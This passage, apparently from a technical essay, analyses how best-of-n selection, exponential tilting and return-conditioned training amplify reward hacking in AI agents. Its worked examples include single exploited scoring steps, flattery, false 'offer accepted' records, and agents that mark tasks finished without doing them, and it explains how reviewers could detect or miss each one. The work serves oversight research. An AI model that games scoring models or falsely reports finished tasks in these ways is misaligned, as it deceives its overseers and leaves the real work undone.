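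- All the steps together can rise slightly. The total must then be 5.8 standard deviations above its mean, which for a normal distribution has a probability of about 4 in a billion.

The single jump is nearly 200,000 times as likely as many small shifts. The chance that two of the steps split the excess, with both exceeding 26.5, is about 1 in 70,000, or about a fiftieth of the chance of a single jump. Runs with a total of 200 are common enough to matter in practice, since a search through 1,000 runs would find one about half the time.

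A reviewer who has the reward of each step can easily find this kind of hack. The largest reward in an ordinary run is typically about 5, so sorting the actions by reward makes an action with a reward of 50 stand out. Checking 5 of the 100 actions at random would find it only 5% of the time. The reviewer still has to judge whether the action is a hack, since the high reward could come from a real success if true reward has a heavier tail than error.

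The theorem implies that if the heavy tail comes from errors independent of true reward, best-of-$n$ with a large $n$ returns a run in which 99 actions are no better than without selection and one exploits the scoring model. The company can check for this by rescoring the run without its highest-scoring step. In the Pareto example, this lowers the total from 200 to about 148.5, the total for 99 ordinary steps.

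### Totals that either route can reach

Less extreme totals can arise in both ways. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, study where one route takes over from the other. For power-law tails with finite variance, under mild conditions, the probabilities of the two routes simply add:

$$P\big(R - \mathbb{E}[R] \ge x\big) \approx \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}\right) + T\,\bar F(x).$$

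Here $\bar\Phi$ is the tail of the standard normal distribution, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one step, and $\bar F(x)$ is the probability that one step exceeds its own mean by $x$. The first term covers many small shifts and the second covers one jump. This is what the formula gives for the Pareto example, although with only 100 steps it is rough for the lower totals.

| Total required (average 150) | Many small shifts | One jump | Share of passing runs with a jump |
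|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 4.2% | 2.2% | 35% |
| 170 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 49% |
| 175 | 0.20% | 0.54% | 73% |
| 180 | 0.03% | 0.32% | 92% |
| 200 | 4 in a billion | 0.07% | practically all |

If the tail falls as $1/x^\beta$ with $\beta > 2$, the two routes are about equally likely when

$$x^2 \approx \sigma^2(\beta-2)\,T\log T.$$

For the Pareto example, this gives an excess of 18.6, close to the 20 in the table. About 1 in 50 ordinary runs reaches a total of 170, so the best of 10 runs would usually get its high total from many slightly higher steps, while the best of 1,000 would usually get it from one extreme step.

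In longer runs, the changeover happens at a rarer excess. With 10,000 steps, the two routes are equally likely at an excess of about 290, which only about one run in 1,200 reaches. By the central limit theorem, the total gets closer to normal as $T$ grows, except in the far tail, so a fixed $n$ becomes too small to sample the totals that come from jumps. If the tail is so heavy that $\beta$ is below 2, the variance is infinite and there is no changeover, because every unusually large excess comes from one jump.

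Berger and colleagues prove that, in the limit, runs near the changeover almost never combine a moderately large step with a moderate rise in the rest. The largest step's share of the excess is close to 0 in some of the passing runs and close to 1 in all the others. At a threshold of 170, about half the passing runs contain a noticeable jump. A reviewer can therefore start with the largest step, but finding nothing there doesn't rule out a hack. Any hack in such a run is likely to be spread across many steps, and finding it requires counting.

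The size of the total also helps distinguish the two cases. Runs without a jump barely pass the threshold, whereas the margin for runs with a jump has a power-law tail. In the Pareto example with a threshold of 170, runs without a jump pass by about 3 points on average, and runs with a jump pass by about 11. Runs that pass by a wide margin are therefore the best ones to check for a single exploited step.

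### Light-tailed steps that still jump

The distinction between light and heavy tails doesn't settle every case. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (Lehtomaa, 2018) considers two independent steps, each with density $f$, whose total $d$ is known. The density of a split into $x$ and $d - x$ is then proportional to $f(x)f(d-x)$. For normal rewards, this is highest when the two steps are equal. For power-law rewards, it is highest when one step takes nearly all of the total. For exponential rewards, the product doesn't depend on $x$, so every split is equally likely.

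Under mild conditions, the two steps share a very large total equally if the logarithm of $f$ eventually curves downwards, as for the normal, and the total comes entirely from one of them if it eventually curves upwards, as for the power law. A density proportional to $e^{-x-\sqrt{x}}$ is light-tailed, but its logarithm curves upwards. With a total of 10,000, giving everything to one step has about $e^{41}$ times the density of an equal split. A density proportional to $e^{-x+\sqrt{x}}$ has a heavier tail but leads to equal shares, because its logarithm curves downwards.

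This is compatible with the Gibbs conditioning principle because the two results concern different limits. Lehtomaa fixes the number of steps and lets the total grow, while the Gibbs principle fixes the average and lets the number of steps grow. The results are connected through tilting. Tilting every step by the same $\lambda$ multiplies each run's probability by a factor that depends only on its total, so it doesn't change how a known total is split among the steps. Steps with density proportional to $e^{-x-\sqrt{x}}$ therefore split a known total exactly as steps with density proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ do. The second density is heavy-tailed and has a mean of 6, compared with about 0.65 for the first.

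In a long run of such steps, an average reward anywhere between 0.65 and 6 comes from a small shift in every step. No tilt can produce an average above 6, so if the run's average is well above that, one step contributes nearly all of the reward beyond that level. A light tail therefore rules out a single jump only for averages up to the highest mean that a tilt can reach. Normal and exponential rewards have no such limit. A company that checks a scoring model's tail on ordinary outputs and finds it light can't conclude from this alone that very strong selection will spread evenly over the steps.

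### Several large steps under a cap

Suppose now that the company clips each step's reward at a cap. If the excess is larger than the cap, one step can't supply it. Kerriou and Mörters (2022), in *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs*, consider steps with power-law tails up to a cap that grows in proportion to the number of steps. They prove that the excess comes from as few large steps as can supply it, and that the other steps remain ordinary on average. If the excess is 2.4 times the cap, for example, exactly three steps are large.

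In the Pareto example, suppose the company caps each reward at 100 and looks for a total of 300, which is 150 above average. One large step is not enough, because it can add at most 98.5 to the average total. The probability that two large steps together supply the excess is about 9 in 100 million. The probability that one step reaches the cap and the other 99 jointly supply the remaining 51.5 is only about 1 in 7 trillion. In roughly 70% of the runs with two large steps, at least one is exactly at the cap.

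A reviewer should therefore look at several of the largest steps and be suspicious of rewards at the maximum. Removing only the largest step and rescoring the run would leave a second exploit in place, and the total would still be well above average. The cap does make such runs more than 300 times rarer, since without it a single jump would produce an excess of 150 with a probability of about 3 in 100,000.

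If the cap is much lower and stays fixed as runs get longer, a high total again comes from many small shifts. The step rewards are then light-tailed, and every average below the cap can be reached by exponentially tilting their distribution, so Cramér's theorem and the Gibbs principle apply. Clipping step rewards tightly therefore prevents one large exploit from determining which run scores highest, but a small exploit that the agent can repeat at many steps still raises the total. Clipping also makes the remaining hacking harder to see in any single action.

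This assumes that the reviewer divides the total in the right way. Kerriou and Mörters's application to random graphs shows how much the division can matter. Each point on a grid has a random radius with a power-law tail and links to every other point within that radius. When the graph has far more links than expected, a few points have sent almost all of the extra ones, but no point receives more than a tiny share of the total. Counting links by where they arrive therefore hides the concentration. The rewards in an agent's run could behave similarly. If the agent falsely records early on that a customer has accepted an offer, and the scoring model rewards each later message for being consistent with that record, the extra reward is spread over dozens of messages even though a single action caused it.

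## What changes when the steps are correlated

When one early action affects the rewards of many later steps, as the false record of an accepted offer does, those rewards are not independent. A single lucky action can then raise all of them, so selecting for a high total mostly selects for that action.

### A cause that every step shares

Suppose the agent settles on a tone in its first message and keeps to it, and the tone slightly affects every reward in the run. A simple model is

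$$r_t = \sqrt{\rho}\,C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_t,$$

where $C$ is the effect of the tone, drawn once per run, and $e_t$ is a separate draw for each step. All of these draws are standard normal and independent of each other. Each reward then has mean 0 and variance 1, as in the independent case, and any two rewards have correlation $\rho$.

With $\rho = 0.1$, the tone explains only 10% of the variance of a single reward, but over 100 steps its effect accumulates while the separate draws largely cancel. The variance of the total is $T + T(T-1)\rho = 1{,}090$, of which the tone contributes 1,000. The standard deviation is 33 instead of 10, and the best of 1,000 runs totals 107 on average. Each step shifts by about 1.07, compared with 0.32 for independent steps, and the tone supplies about 92% of that shift. In the winning run, $C$ is about 3.1 standard deviations above its mean, while a typical $e_t$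 is less than a tenth of a standard deviation above its own. With independent steps, reaching a total of 107 would take about $10^{26}$ runs.

Making the runs longer no longer shrinks the shift per step toward zero. For the best of 1,000 runs, the shift per step is now $3.24\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/T}$, which never falls below $3.24\sqrt{\rho}$.

| Steps per run | Shift if independent | Shift if correlation is 0.1 | Share from the common cause |
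|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 1.07 | 92% |
| 400 | 0.16 | 1.04 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 99.9% |

Each step also diverges by nearly 0.6 nats, about ten times the limit for independent steps, because one change in $C$ affects all 100 steps. This makes the reviewer's job easier, since even one randomly chosen step is fairly informative. A reward above 0.5 occurs at about 73% of the steps in winning runs and 31% in ordinary ones.

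The effect on reward hacking depends on whether the common cause is something the company wants. If the tone is flattery, which the scoring model wrongly rewards, and the separate draws reflect real quality, then error makes up 10% of the variance of each reward but 92% of the reward gained through selection. A company that tested its scoring model on single messages would find it fairly accurate and could still select mostly for flattery. If the tone instead reflects a careful reading of the complaint, and the separate draws are errors, then real quality makes up 92% of the gain.

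Selecting at every step, by contrast, can't change $C$ in this model, because all the candidates for a given message come from the same run and share its tone. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates at each step gains about 3.07 per step, entirely from the separate draws. Leaving the tone unchanged would help a company worried about flattery, but selecting at every step still gives up most of best-of-$n$'s protection against rare disasters.

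### A rare kind of run

A common cause can also affect either every step of a run or none. Suppose 99.9% of runs are honest, with a mean reward of 0 per step, and 0.1% use an exploit throughout, with a mean reward of 1 per step. Within each kind of run, step rewards are independent and normal with variance 1. Over 100 steps, total reward averages 0 for honest runs and 100 for exploiting runs, with a standard deviation of 10 for each kind.

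| Total must exceed | Runs kept | Average reward per step in the honest runs kept | Exploiting runs among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 0.15 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.24 | 4% |
| 30 | 0.23% | 0.33 | 43% |
| 40 | 0.10% | 0.42 | 97% |
| 50 | 0.10% | 0.52 | 99.97% |

At low thresholds, selection raises each step's reward a little, as it does when the steps are independent. Raising the threshold from 20 to 40 changes the surviving runs from nearly all honest to nearly all exploiting, without an intermediate stage in which runs exploit a little. Among runs with totals above 30, the average reward per step is about 0.61, but hardly any run has an average near that. The honest runs average about 0.33 and the exploiting ones about 1, and only about 1 in 360 of the surviving runs has a total between 50 and 75.

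This happens because honest runs become less likely to reach a given average as they get longer, while the chance that a run is an exploiting one stays the same. The log-probability that an honest run averages at least $a$ falls by about $a^2/2$ nats per step. The log-probability of an exploiting run is $-\log 1{,}000$, or −6.9 nats, at any length. An honest run of 100 steps exceeds 30 with probability 0.00135, or −6.6 nats, so at that length a high total is almost equally likely to come from either kind of run. If runs have 400 steps and the company still asks for an average of 0.3, an honest run succeeds about once in a billion tries. Even an exploit that occurs in only one run in a million would then make up 99.9% of the runs that pass. Rarer exploits can therefore dominate the passing runs when tasks are long.

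An exploiting run almost always beats every honest one, so best-of-$n$ returns an exploit whenever the sample contains one, which has probability $1 - 0.999^n$. This is 1% at $n = 10$, 9.5% at $n = 100$ and 63% at $n = 1{,}000$. At $n = 100$, selection makes exploits 95 times as common, close to the maximum possible factor of $n$. A reviewer who reads $n$ unselected runs has the same probability of encountering an exploit. Reading 3,000 runs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, if the reviewer recognises it.

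An exponential tilt switches even more abruptly. It multiplies the odds of an exploiting run by $e^{100\lambda}$, so exploits make up 13% of runs at $\lambda = 0.05$ and 96% at $\lambda = 0.1$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the honest steps have shifted by only 0.1. Ideal training with a KL penalty could therefore look harmless at one penalty weight and produce almost only exploits at half that weight.

This effect is hard to detect from the correlation between steps, which is only about 0.001 in the mixture because so few runs use the exploit. With a normal common factor, a correlation of 0.001 would raise the shift in the best of 1,000 runs only from 0.32 to 0.34. A company that measured correlations on ordinary runs would learn little about which model applied to its agent. The same mathematics applies when the rare kind of run is good. If one run in 1,000 finds the real cause of a complaint and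 resolves it, selection picks out that run just as efficiently.

It also matters whether the company sets a minimum total or an exact one. Nearly all runs with a total above 50 are exploits, but only 0.1% of runs with a total of exactly 50 are. A total of 50 is five standard deviations from both the exploit average and the average for other runs, so it doesn't change the original odds. The exploits above 50 mostly have totals near 100.

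### Steps that depend on the current state

An agent may also start or stop using an exploit partway through a run. The standard model for this is a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Chetrite and Touchette (2014), in *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations*, studied how such a system behaves when its average over a long run is unusually high. Under certain conditions, the runs with this high average behave like runs of another Markov chain, the *driven process*, which reaches the same average without selection.

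Let $P(x\to y)$ be the original probability of moving from state $x$ to state $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for arriving in $y$. The driven process has transition probabilities

$$P_\lambda(x\to y) = \frac{P(x\to y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}\,h(y)}{\zeta\,h(x)}, \qquad \zeta\,h(x) = \sum_y P(x\to y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}\,h(y).$$

The factor $e^{\lambda r(y)}$ is the usual tilt by the immediate reward. The new factor, $h(y)$, is proportional to the average of $e^{\lambda \times \text{future reward}}$ over long runs that start at $y$. The second equation determines the growth rate $\zeta$ and, up to a constant factor, $h$ (in matrix terms, the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector). A transition becomes more likely if its immediate reward is high or if it leads to a state from which high rewards are more likely later. When the steps are independent, future rewards don't depend on the current state,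 so $h$ is constant and cancels, leaving the ordinary tilt.

Suppose an agent has an ordinary state with reward 0 and a shortcut state with reward 1, in which it marks tasks as finished without doing them. It enters the shortcut state with probability 1% per step and leaves it with probability 10%, so it normally spends 9% of its time there. The company selects long runs in which the average reward is 0.5. The calculation gives $e^\lambda = 1.1$ and $\zeta \approx 1.023$, and $h$ is about three times as high in the shortcut state as in the ordinary one.

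| | Original | Tilted by immediate reward only | Driven process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering the shortcut state | 1% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Chance of leaving it | 10% | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| Share of time spent there | 9% | 11% | 50% |

Tilting by immediate reward alone barely affects the agent's behaviour, so most of the change comes from prospects for future reward. The typical visit to the shortcut state lengthens from 10 steps to 31. The reward never exceeds 1, so a reviewer who looked only for actions with unusually high rewards would find none. The change shows in how readily the agent enters the shortcut state and how long it stays there.

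Chetrite and Touchette (2015), in *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes*, show that of the Markov processes that typically reach the required average, the driven process has the smallest KL divergence per step from the original. The driven process is therefore the counterpart of the tilted step in the Gibbs conditioning principle. In the example, this divergence is 0.025 nats per step. If each step instead had an independent 9% chance of earning a point, an average of 0.5 would require a divergence of 0.55 nats per step. Persistence makes high totals far less rare, so a company can reach them with far fewer samples.

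The formula describes the middle of a long run. Near the end, little future reward is left, so the two states differ less in the reward they can still lead to. At the last step, only the immediate reward counts, and the chance of entering the shortcut state falls to 1.1%. In *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling*, Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020) point out that transition probabilities that vary with time can reproduce the tilted distribution exactly for a run of any fixed length. They also show that searching for these probabilities is a form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Ideal penalised training would therefore make an agent more likely to take an unrewarded action that gives access to later rewards.

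### When the driven process describes the surviving runs

In the limit of long runs, the driven process and the surviving runs have the same typical behaviour, such as the share of time spent in each state, but their fluctuations can differ. For example, if the company keeps only runs with an average of exactly 0.5, the average doesn't vary among those runs, whereas in the driven process it varies slightly from run to run.

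Chetrite and Touchette require the probability of an average $a$ to fall roughly as $e^{-T I(a)}$, with a rate $I(a)$ that is convex at the chosen level. They also require a gap between $\zeta$ and the rest of the spectrum, which exists if the influence of the starting state fades quickly enough. The two-state agent meets these conditions, but heavy-tailed rewards generally don't.

The mixture of honest and exploiting runs fails the convexity condition because its rate is zero at averages of 0 and 1 and positive in between. Nearly all runs with an average of exactly 0.4 are honest, but no tilt makes them typical, because any tilt strong enough to raise honest runs that far produces exploiting runs instead. Chetrite and Touchette prove that no driven process exists at such levels. They conjecture that this happens when a system has several phases that a single Markov process with fixed transition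 probabilities can't represent. The two-state agent approaches this case as switching becomes rarer. If it switched only once in a million steps, a run of 100 steps would almost always stay in one state, and selection would be between two kinds of run.

Another exception arises when selection affects only the end of a run. Chetrite and Touchette illustrate this with a randomly moving particle that a force constantly pulls back towards zero. They require the particle to finish at a target whose distance from zero grows in proportion to the length of the run. The particle then moves normally for most of the run and heads for the target only near the end, in a final stretch whose duration doesn't grow with the length of the run. The driven process in this case is the original process, which almost never reaches the target.

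An agent scored only on its final message could behave similarly. If earlier messages have little lasting influence, selection would mainly change the last few messages, and a reviewer who sampled from the whole conversation would probably miss the change. This doesn't apply if the final score depends on everything the agent wrote.

### Shared causes and heavy tails

With heavy-tailed rewards, a high total from independent steps usually comes from one huge step. Foss and Richards (2008), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, ask when this remains true for steps that share a common cause and are independent once it is known. Their condition is roughly that no value of the cause makes a huge step too much more likely than it is on average, except values that are themselves much rarer than a huge step. Under the precise condition, the chance that the total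 exceeds a very high level is approximately the sum of the chances that each step exceeds it alone.

In one example, each step is the sum of its own heavy-tailed part and a part shared by all the steps. If the individual part has the heavier tail, a single step dominates the total once the total is large enough. If the shared part has the heavier tail, the condition fails, and extreme totals come from runs in which all the steps are large together.

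However, the theorem's prediction of a single big jump may become accurate only at extremely high totals. Suppose the individual parts exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ and the shared part exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^4$, for $x \ge 1$. Over 100 steps, the total includes the shared part 100 times, so the shared part contributes more than 1,000 if it exceeds 10, which happens once in 10,000 runs. The chance that any step's individual part exceeds 1,000 is about 1 in 10 million. A single jump becomes the more likely explanation only at totals above about a million, which occur in roughly one run in $10^{16}$. At any $n$ a company could use, best-of-$n$ would return a run in which the shared part was unusually high, even though the theorem's conditions hold.

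A shared cause can also determine how heavy the tails are. Foss and Richards consider steps that exceed $x$ with probability $e^{-x^\beta}$, where $\beta$ is drawn from a uniform distribution once per run and applies to every step in it. The single-jump pattern holds if $\beta$ always stays above some positive minimum, but fails if $\beta$ can be arbitrarily close to zero. For two steps and $\beta$ uniform between 0 and 1, when a given step is enormous, the other is too about 22% of the time. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, which would make it greater than 1.) A high total still requires a big jump, but in about one in eight runs with a high total, both steps have jumped. A badly broken scoring model could produce this pattern, since the fault that allows one absurd reward in a run also allows others.

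Long stays in a favourable state can also produce very high totals, without one big jump. In *The principle of a single big jump*, Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary (2005) study how a running total that drifts downwards on average reaches an unusually high peak, when its steps are heavy-tailed and their distribution depends on a background process. If the average step is clearly negative in every background state, one big jump is the usual explanation. If the average step is positive in some states, they also require that long cycles of the background process be rarer than big jumps, and they give an example in which the result fails without this condition. For instance, an agent that occasionally got stuck in a profitable shortcut for a very long time could reach a high total without any single large reward. If the background process has finitely many states, as with the two-state agent,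 very long cycles are exponentially rare, so heavy-tailed jumps remain the usual explanation at extreme levels.

### High totals from one part of a run

Independent steps are interchangeable, so shuffling the steps of selected runs doesn't change their distribution. If selection changes the average step, it therefore changes every step. This also holds for the common-factor model and the mixture, but not for steps that depend on a state. In that case, selection can change one part of a run without changing another.

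Suppose an agent starts in the shortcut state, leaves it with probability 10% after each step and never returns. An ordinary run has about 10 shortcut steps. If the company keeps only 100-step runs that score at least 50 points, about 1 in 175 passes. On average, the runs that pass take the shortcut for about the first 59 steps and behave normally for the rest. Their average reward is about 0.59 per step, but each step earns 1 before the switch and 0 after it.

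*Dynamical phase transition in Brownian motion via sharp large deviations* (Budway, Sasada and Shkolnikov, 2026) proves a similar result for a less artificial system. The system is a particle that moves randomly while a constant drift carries it away, conditioned on spending at least a given share of its time in the band between −1 and 1. When that share is above a critical value, the particle follows one new pattern of movement that keeps it near the band throughout. Below that value, the particle stays near the band for only a fraction of the time and then drifts away as if there had been no conditioning.

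With a drift of 1 and a start at 0, their equations give a critical share of about 79%. If the requirement is 40%, the particle spends about 79% of its time in the band during roughly the first half of the run, and then leaves. Leaving early is more likely because the noise must keep offsetting the drift for as long as the particle stays near the band, even at moments when it is outside it. Spreading the required time over the whole run lowers the log-probability by about 0.53 nats per unit of time, compared with about 0.35 for concentrating it in the first half. Over 50 units of time, the concentrated route is therefore about 8,000 times as likely, ignoring factors that change more slowly than exponentially.

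A lower requirement therefore shortens the period of unusual behaviour without making it milder. With a requirement of 20% instead of 40%, the particle would still spend 79% of its time in the band at first, but would leave after about a quarter of the run. If an agent similarly tends to abandon an exploit for good, a modest threshold would select runs that exploit heavily at the start and look normal afterwards, so a reviewer who checked only the later actions would find nothing wrong.

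This result also fills a gap in the theory. The usual proofs of the Gibbs conditioning principle assume the steps are interchangeable, and the only general theorem Budway and colleagues know of for Markov processes covers chains with finitely many states. Chetrite and Touchette's equivalence compares the probabilities of whole runs and ignores factors that grow more slowly than exponentially. It doesn't establish how the process behaves during a particular stretch of the run. To prove how it behaves there, Budway and colleagues had to calculate the probability of the rare event much more precisely.

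Their proof covers a drifting particle, and they expect it to extend to some other systems that tend to leave and never return. Their arguments suggest that a process that always returns, such as a particle moving randomly in one dimension with no drift, has no such transition. An agent that can return to an exploit at any time is more like the two-state example, in which visits to the shortcut state are scattered over the whole run.

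## Whether a policy trained to aim for high reward behaves like the selected samples

The driven process generates runs like those that selection would have kept, but without any selection. A reward-conditioned policy, which takes the desired score as an input, is a practical way to attempt this. Its runs can differ from the selected ones because the training data contain too few high-scoring runs to learn from, or because those runs scored high by luck, which no policy can repeat.

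### Training with the reward as an input

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, used supervised learning to train agents to follow commands such as "obtain so much total reward in so much time". The training examples come from recorded runs. If an agent earned 7 points in the last 12 steps of a run, its action at the start of those 12 steps becomes an example of what to do when the command is 7 points in 12 steps, so bad runs are useful too. In the pseudocode in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024), the program updates the command after each step the trained agent takes, subtracting the reward received from the amount still wanted and one step from the time left.

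*Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the command to specify whether the return should be above, below or equal to the stated amount. This can matter a great deal because, in the earlier mixture of honest and exploiting runs, exploits produced nearly all totals above 50 but hardly any totals of exactly 50.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The model predicts the next action from a sequence of remaining returns, states and actions. The user picks the first target return, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as the agent receives it.

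*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) built the reward into a language model's pretraining. A thesis on the same work, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), explains that they put a "good" marker before each sentence or line of training text that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, and they generate text by starting from the "good" marker. They compared this objective with four others on three tasks, and none of the others beat it on both human preferences and capabilities. With only two markers, a developer can't ask for anything better than "good", so every request is for a kind of text that the model has seen.

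### What exact conditioning would produce

With unlimited data and a perfect network, Bayes' theorem determines the result. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the policy for a requested return $g$ in state $s$ as

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)},$$

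where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy that generated the data. An action becomes more likely if it more often precedes a return of $g$.

Suppose an agent sends two messages, each curt, adequate or thorough, with the usual rewards (0, 1 and 2) and probabilities (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1). A total of 3 requires one adequate and one thorough message, which happens 6% of the time. If the company asks for 3, the first message is adequate with probability $0.3 \times 0.1/0.06 = 0.5$ and thorough with the same probability. After an adequate message, the remaining target is 2, so the second message must be thorough. The policy therefore reproduces the runs that scored 3, in the same proportions.

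If the company asks for a reward of 4, the policy always sends two thorough messages. If it asks for 5, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the network has to extrapolate.

### Requests that the data barely cover

Requesting a high reward becomes unreliable well before the request is impossible, because few training examples reach that reward. If a company has 100,000 scored replies and asks for a score that one reply in 50,000 reaches, it has about two examples of what it wants. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the loss from limited data grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest probability, in any state, that the logged policy goes on to earn the requested return.

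They also show that $\alpha$ can shrink exponentially with the length of a run even in a deterministic environment. In their example, the better first action leads to a state where the rewarded action gives 1 point per step, but the logged policy takes it only 10% of the time. After the worse first action, the rewarded action gives half a point per step, and the logged policy takes it half the time. Reaching 5 points therefore takes five rewarded actions after the better first action (about 1 chance in 100,000) or ten after the worse one (about 1 in 1,000), so asking for 5 points favours the worse first action by about 100 to 1. Only a request for more than half the maximum return favours the better first action, and with 20 steps the logged policy achieves such a return less than once in 10 billion runs.

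They found the same problem in experiments with neural networks. A simulated point moved across a plane, earning a reward of 1 for each moment in a goal region and losing 1 for each moment in a ring around it. The training data came from a random walk, which spent more time in the ring than in the goal. Neither of the two return-conditioned methods they tested learned to get a positive return. When the reward increased smoothly towards the goal, both performed well.

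That second result shows that a network can learn from low scores what a high score requires, if the trend continues. Suppose that replies with a score of 5 contain one sentence of apology on average, and those with a score of 9 contain three. A network that continues this trend in a straight line would write about 48 sentences of apology when asked for a score of 100. But a network that treats every score above 9 alike would fit the archive equally well, and it would write only three.

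*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that setting the target return too low can produce mediocre imitation, and setting it too high can take the model outside its data. Even within the data, researchers disagree about how closely networks follow the requested return. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) notes that the original Decision Transformer experiments found a strong correlation between requested and achieved returns. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, measured the gap between the two on nine datasets of simulated robots. The Decision Transformer's root-mean-square error averaged 21 points on a scale where an expert scores 100.

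On one dataset for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the error was 29. The Decision Transformer scores about 43 on this dataset when asked for a high return. A policy that ignored its input and always scored 43 would have an error of about 30 if the requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the requests had almost no effect. Results from Chen and colleagues help to explain this: on the same dataset, imitating all the runs scored 43.1, and imitating only the best 10% scored 42.9. The runs came from a single policy of medium skill, so few were much better than the rest. On data from a hopping robot at many stages of training, imitation scored 28 and the Decision Transformer scored 83. Yang and Zhang found an error of 11 on that data.

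Two methods that also push the policy towards actions with high estimated value had larger average errors, of 33 and 34 points, because they tend to score high whatever the request. Yang and Zhang's method reduced the average error to 9 points. It trains a separate network to estimate the value of each action and penalises the policy whenever a higher request leads to an action of lower estimated value.

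They prove that, under idealised assumptions, their policy chooses the action with the highest estimated value as the requested reward goes to infinity. They present this as protection against erratic behaviour. But if a company's reward is flawed, an absurdly high request makes the policy stop imitating its training data and maximise its estimate of that flawed reward. A Decision Transformer given the same request might behave much as before. The effect of conditioning on very high reward therefore depends on the method once the request exceeds the rewards in the data.

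### Luck that a policy cannot repeat

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that gives a reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 10 one time in 20 and otherwise nothing. The agent gambled in every run with a return of 10, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 always gambles and gets 0.5 on average. More data wouldn't help, because the policy has correctly learned which action precedes a return of 10.

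Selected runs and trained policies differ most here. If the logged runs use both actions equally often, the best of 100 runs earns 9.3 on average and is a winning gamble 92% of the time. A policy that perfectly imitates the actions in these selected runs earns 0.54 on average.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove that a policy of this kind reliably achieves a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. The gamble fails this test because it pays off 5% of the time in general but 100% of the time among runs that earned 10. To fix this, they sort the runs into groups such that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict how the environment will respond, then replace each run's return with its group's average. In the example, the groups would be safe runs and gambles, with averages of 1 and 0.5, and a request for 1 would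 produce the safe action.

They tested this on a gambling task, on Connect Four against a random opponent and on the puzzle game 2048, with scores scaled so that the best possible average is 1. The Decision Transformer's best scores were −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57, and their method's were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) likewise separates poor actions from random variation in a single run, and notes that some requested returns are unattainable from a given situation.

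The problem doesn't arise when a fixed scoring model scores a language model's text. The same text always gets the same score, so all the randomness is in the language model's choice of tokens, which a policy can reproduce. If a network exactly learned the token probabilities of drafts that scored above 9, all its drafts would score above 9. It would also learn to exploit any scoring flaw that had raised the selected drafts' scores, since such a flaw works every time.

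A policy that imitates high-scoring drafts does not reproduce the luck in their scores. Suppose a draft's score is its quality plus fresh noise from the judge, both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Drafts selected for a score of 3 have an average quality of 1.5 and average noise of 1.5. A policy that imitates them matches their quality, but the noise in its own scores averages 0, so its drafts score 1.5 on average. Agents that deal with customers or websites are also exposed to luck in the environment, and the gambling example applies to them.

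### Success conditioning changes too little

In Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, the outcome is simply success or failure, and training imitates the actions in successful runs. This includes the common practice of fine-tuning a language model on its own correct answers. Russo proves that the exact result is the solution to an optimisation problem. The policy maximises a first-order estimate of the improvement, subject to a limit on the *chi-squared divergence*,

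$$\chi^2(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\left(\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)} - 1\right)^2.$$

The data determine the limit, which at each state equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean. Russo calls this quantity action-influence. It also equals the relative improvement from changing the action at that state and then following the old policy.

If a policy chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 90% and 60% of the time, it succeeds 75% of the time overall. The better action accounts for $0.45/0.75 = 60\%$ of the successes. A new policy that copies the action frequencies among successes therefore takes the better action 60% of the time and succeeds $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 78\%$ of the time.

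- The relative improvement is $0.03/0.75 = 0.04$.
- Both probabilities changed by a fifth of their old value, so the chi-squared divergence is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.
- The success rates have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a mean of 0.75, so the action-influence is $(0.15/0.75)^2 = 0.04$.

Success conditioning solves the optimisation problem. If the better action has probability $0.5 + x$, the success rate is $0.75 + 0.3x$ and the divergence is $4x^2$. A divergence limit of 0.04 allows $x$ to be at most 0.1, which is the value that success conditioning produces.

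The policy has still closed only a fifth of the gap to the best possible success rate of 90%. In Russo's own, more extreme example, the success rates are 49.5% and 50.5%, and one round raises the average from 50% to 50.005%, or 1% of the possible gain. Exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, and when it fails, it typically does so by hardly changing the policy.

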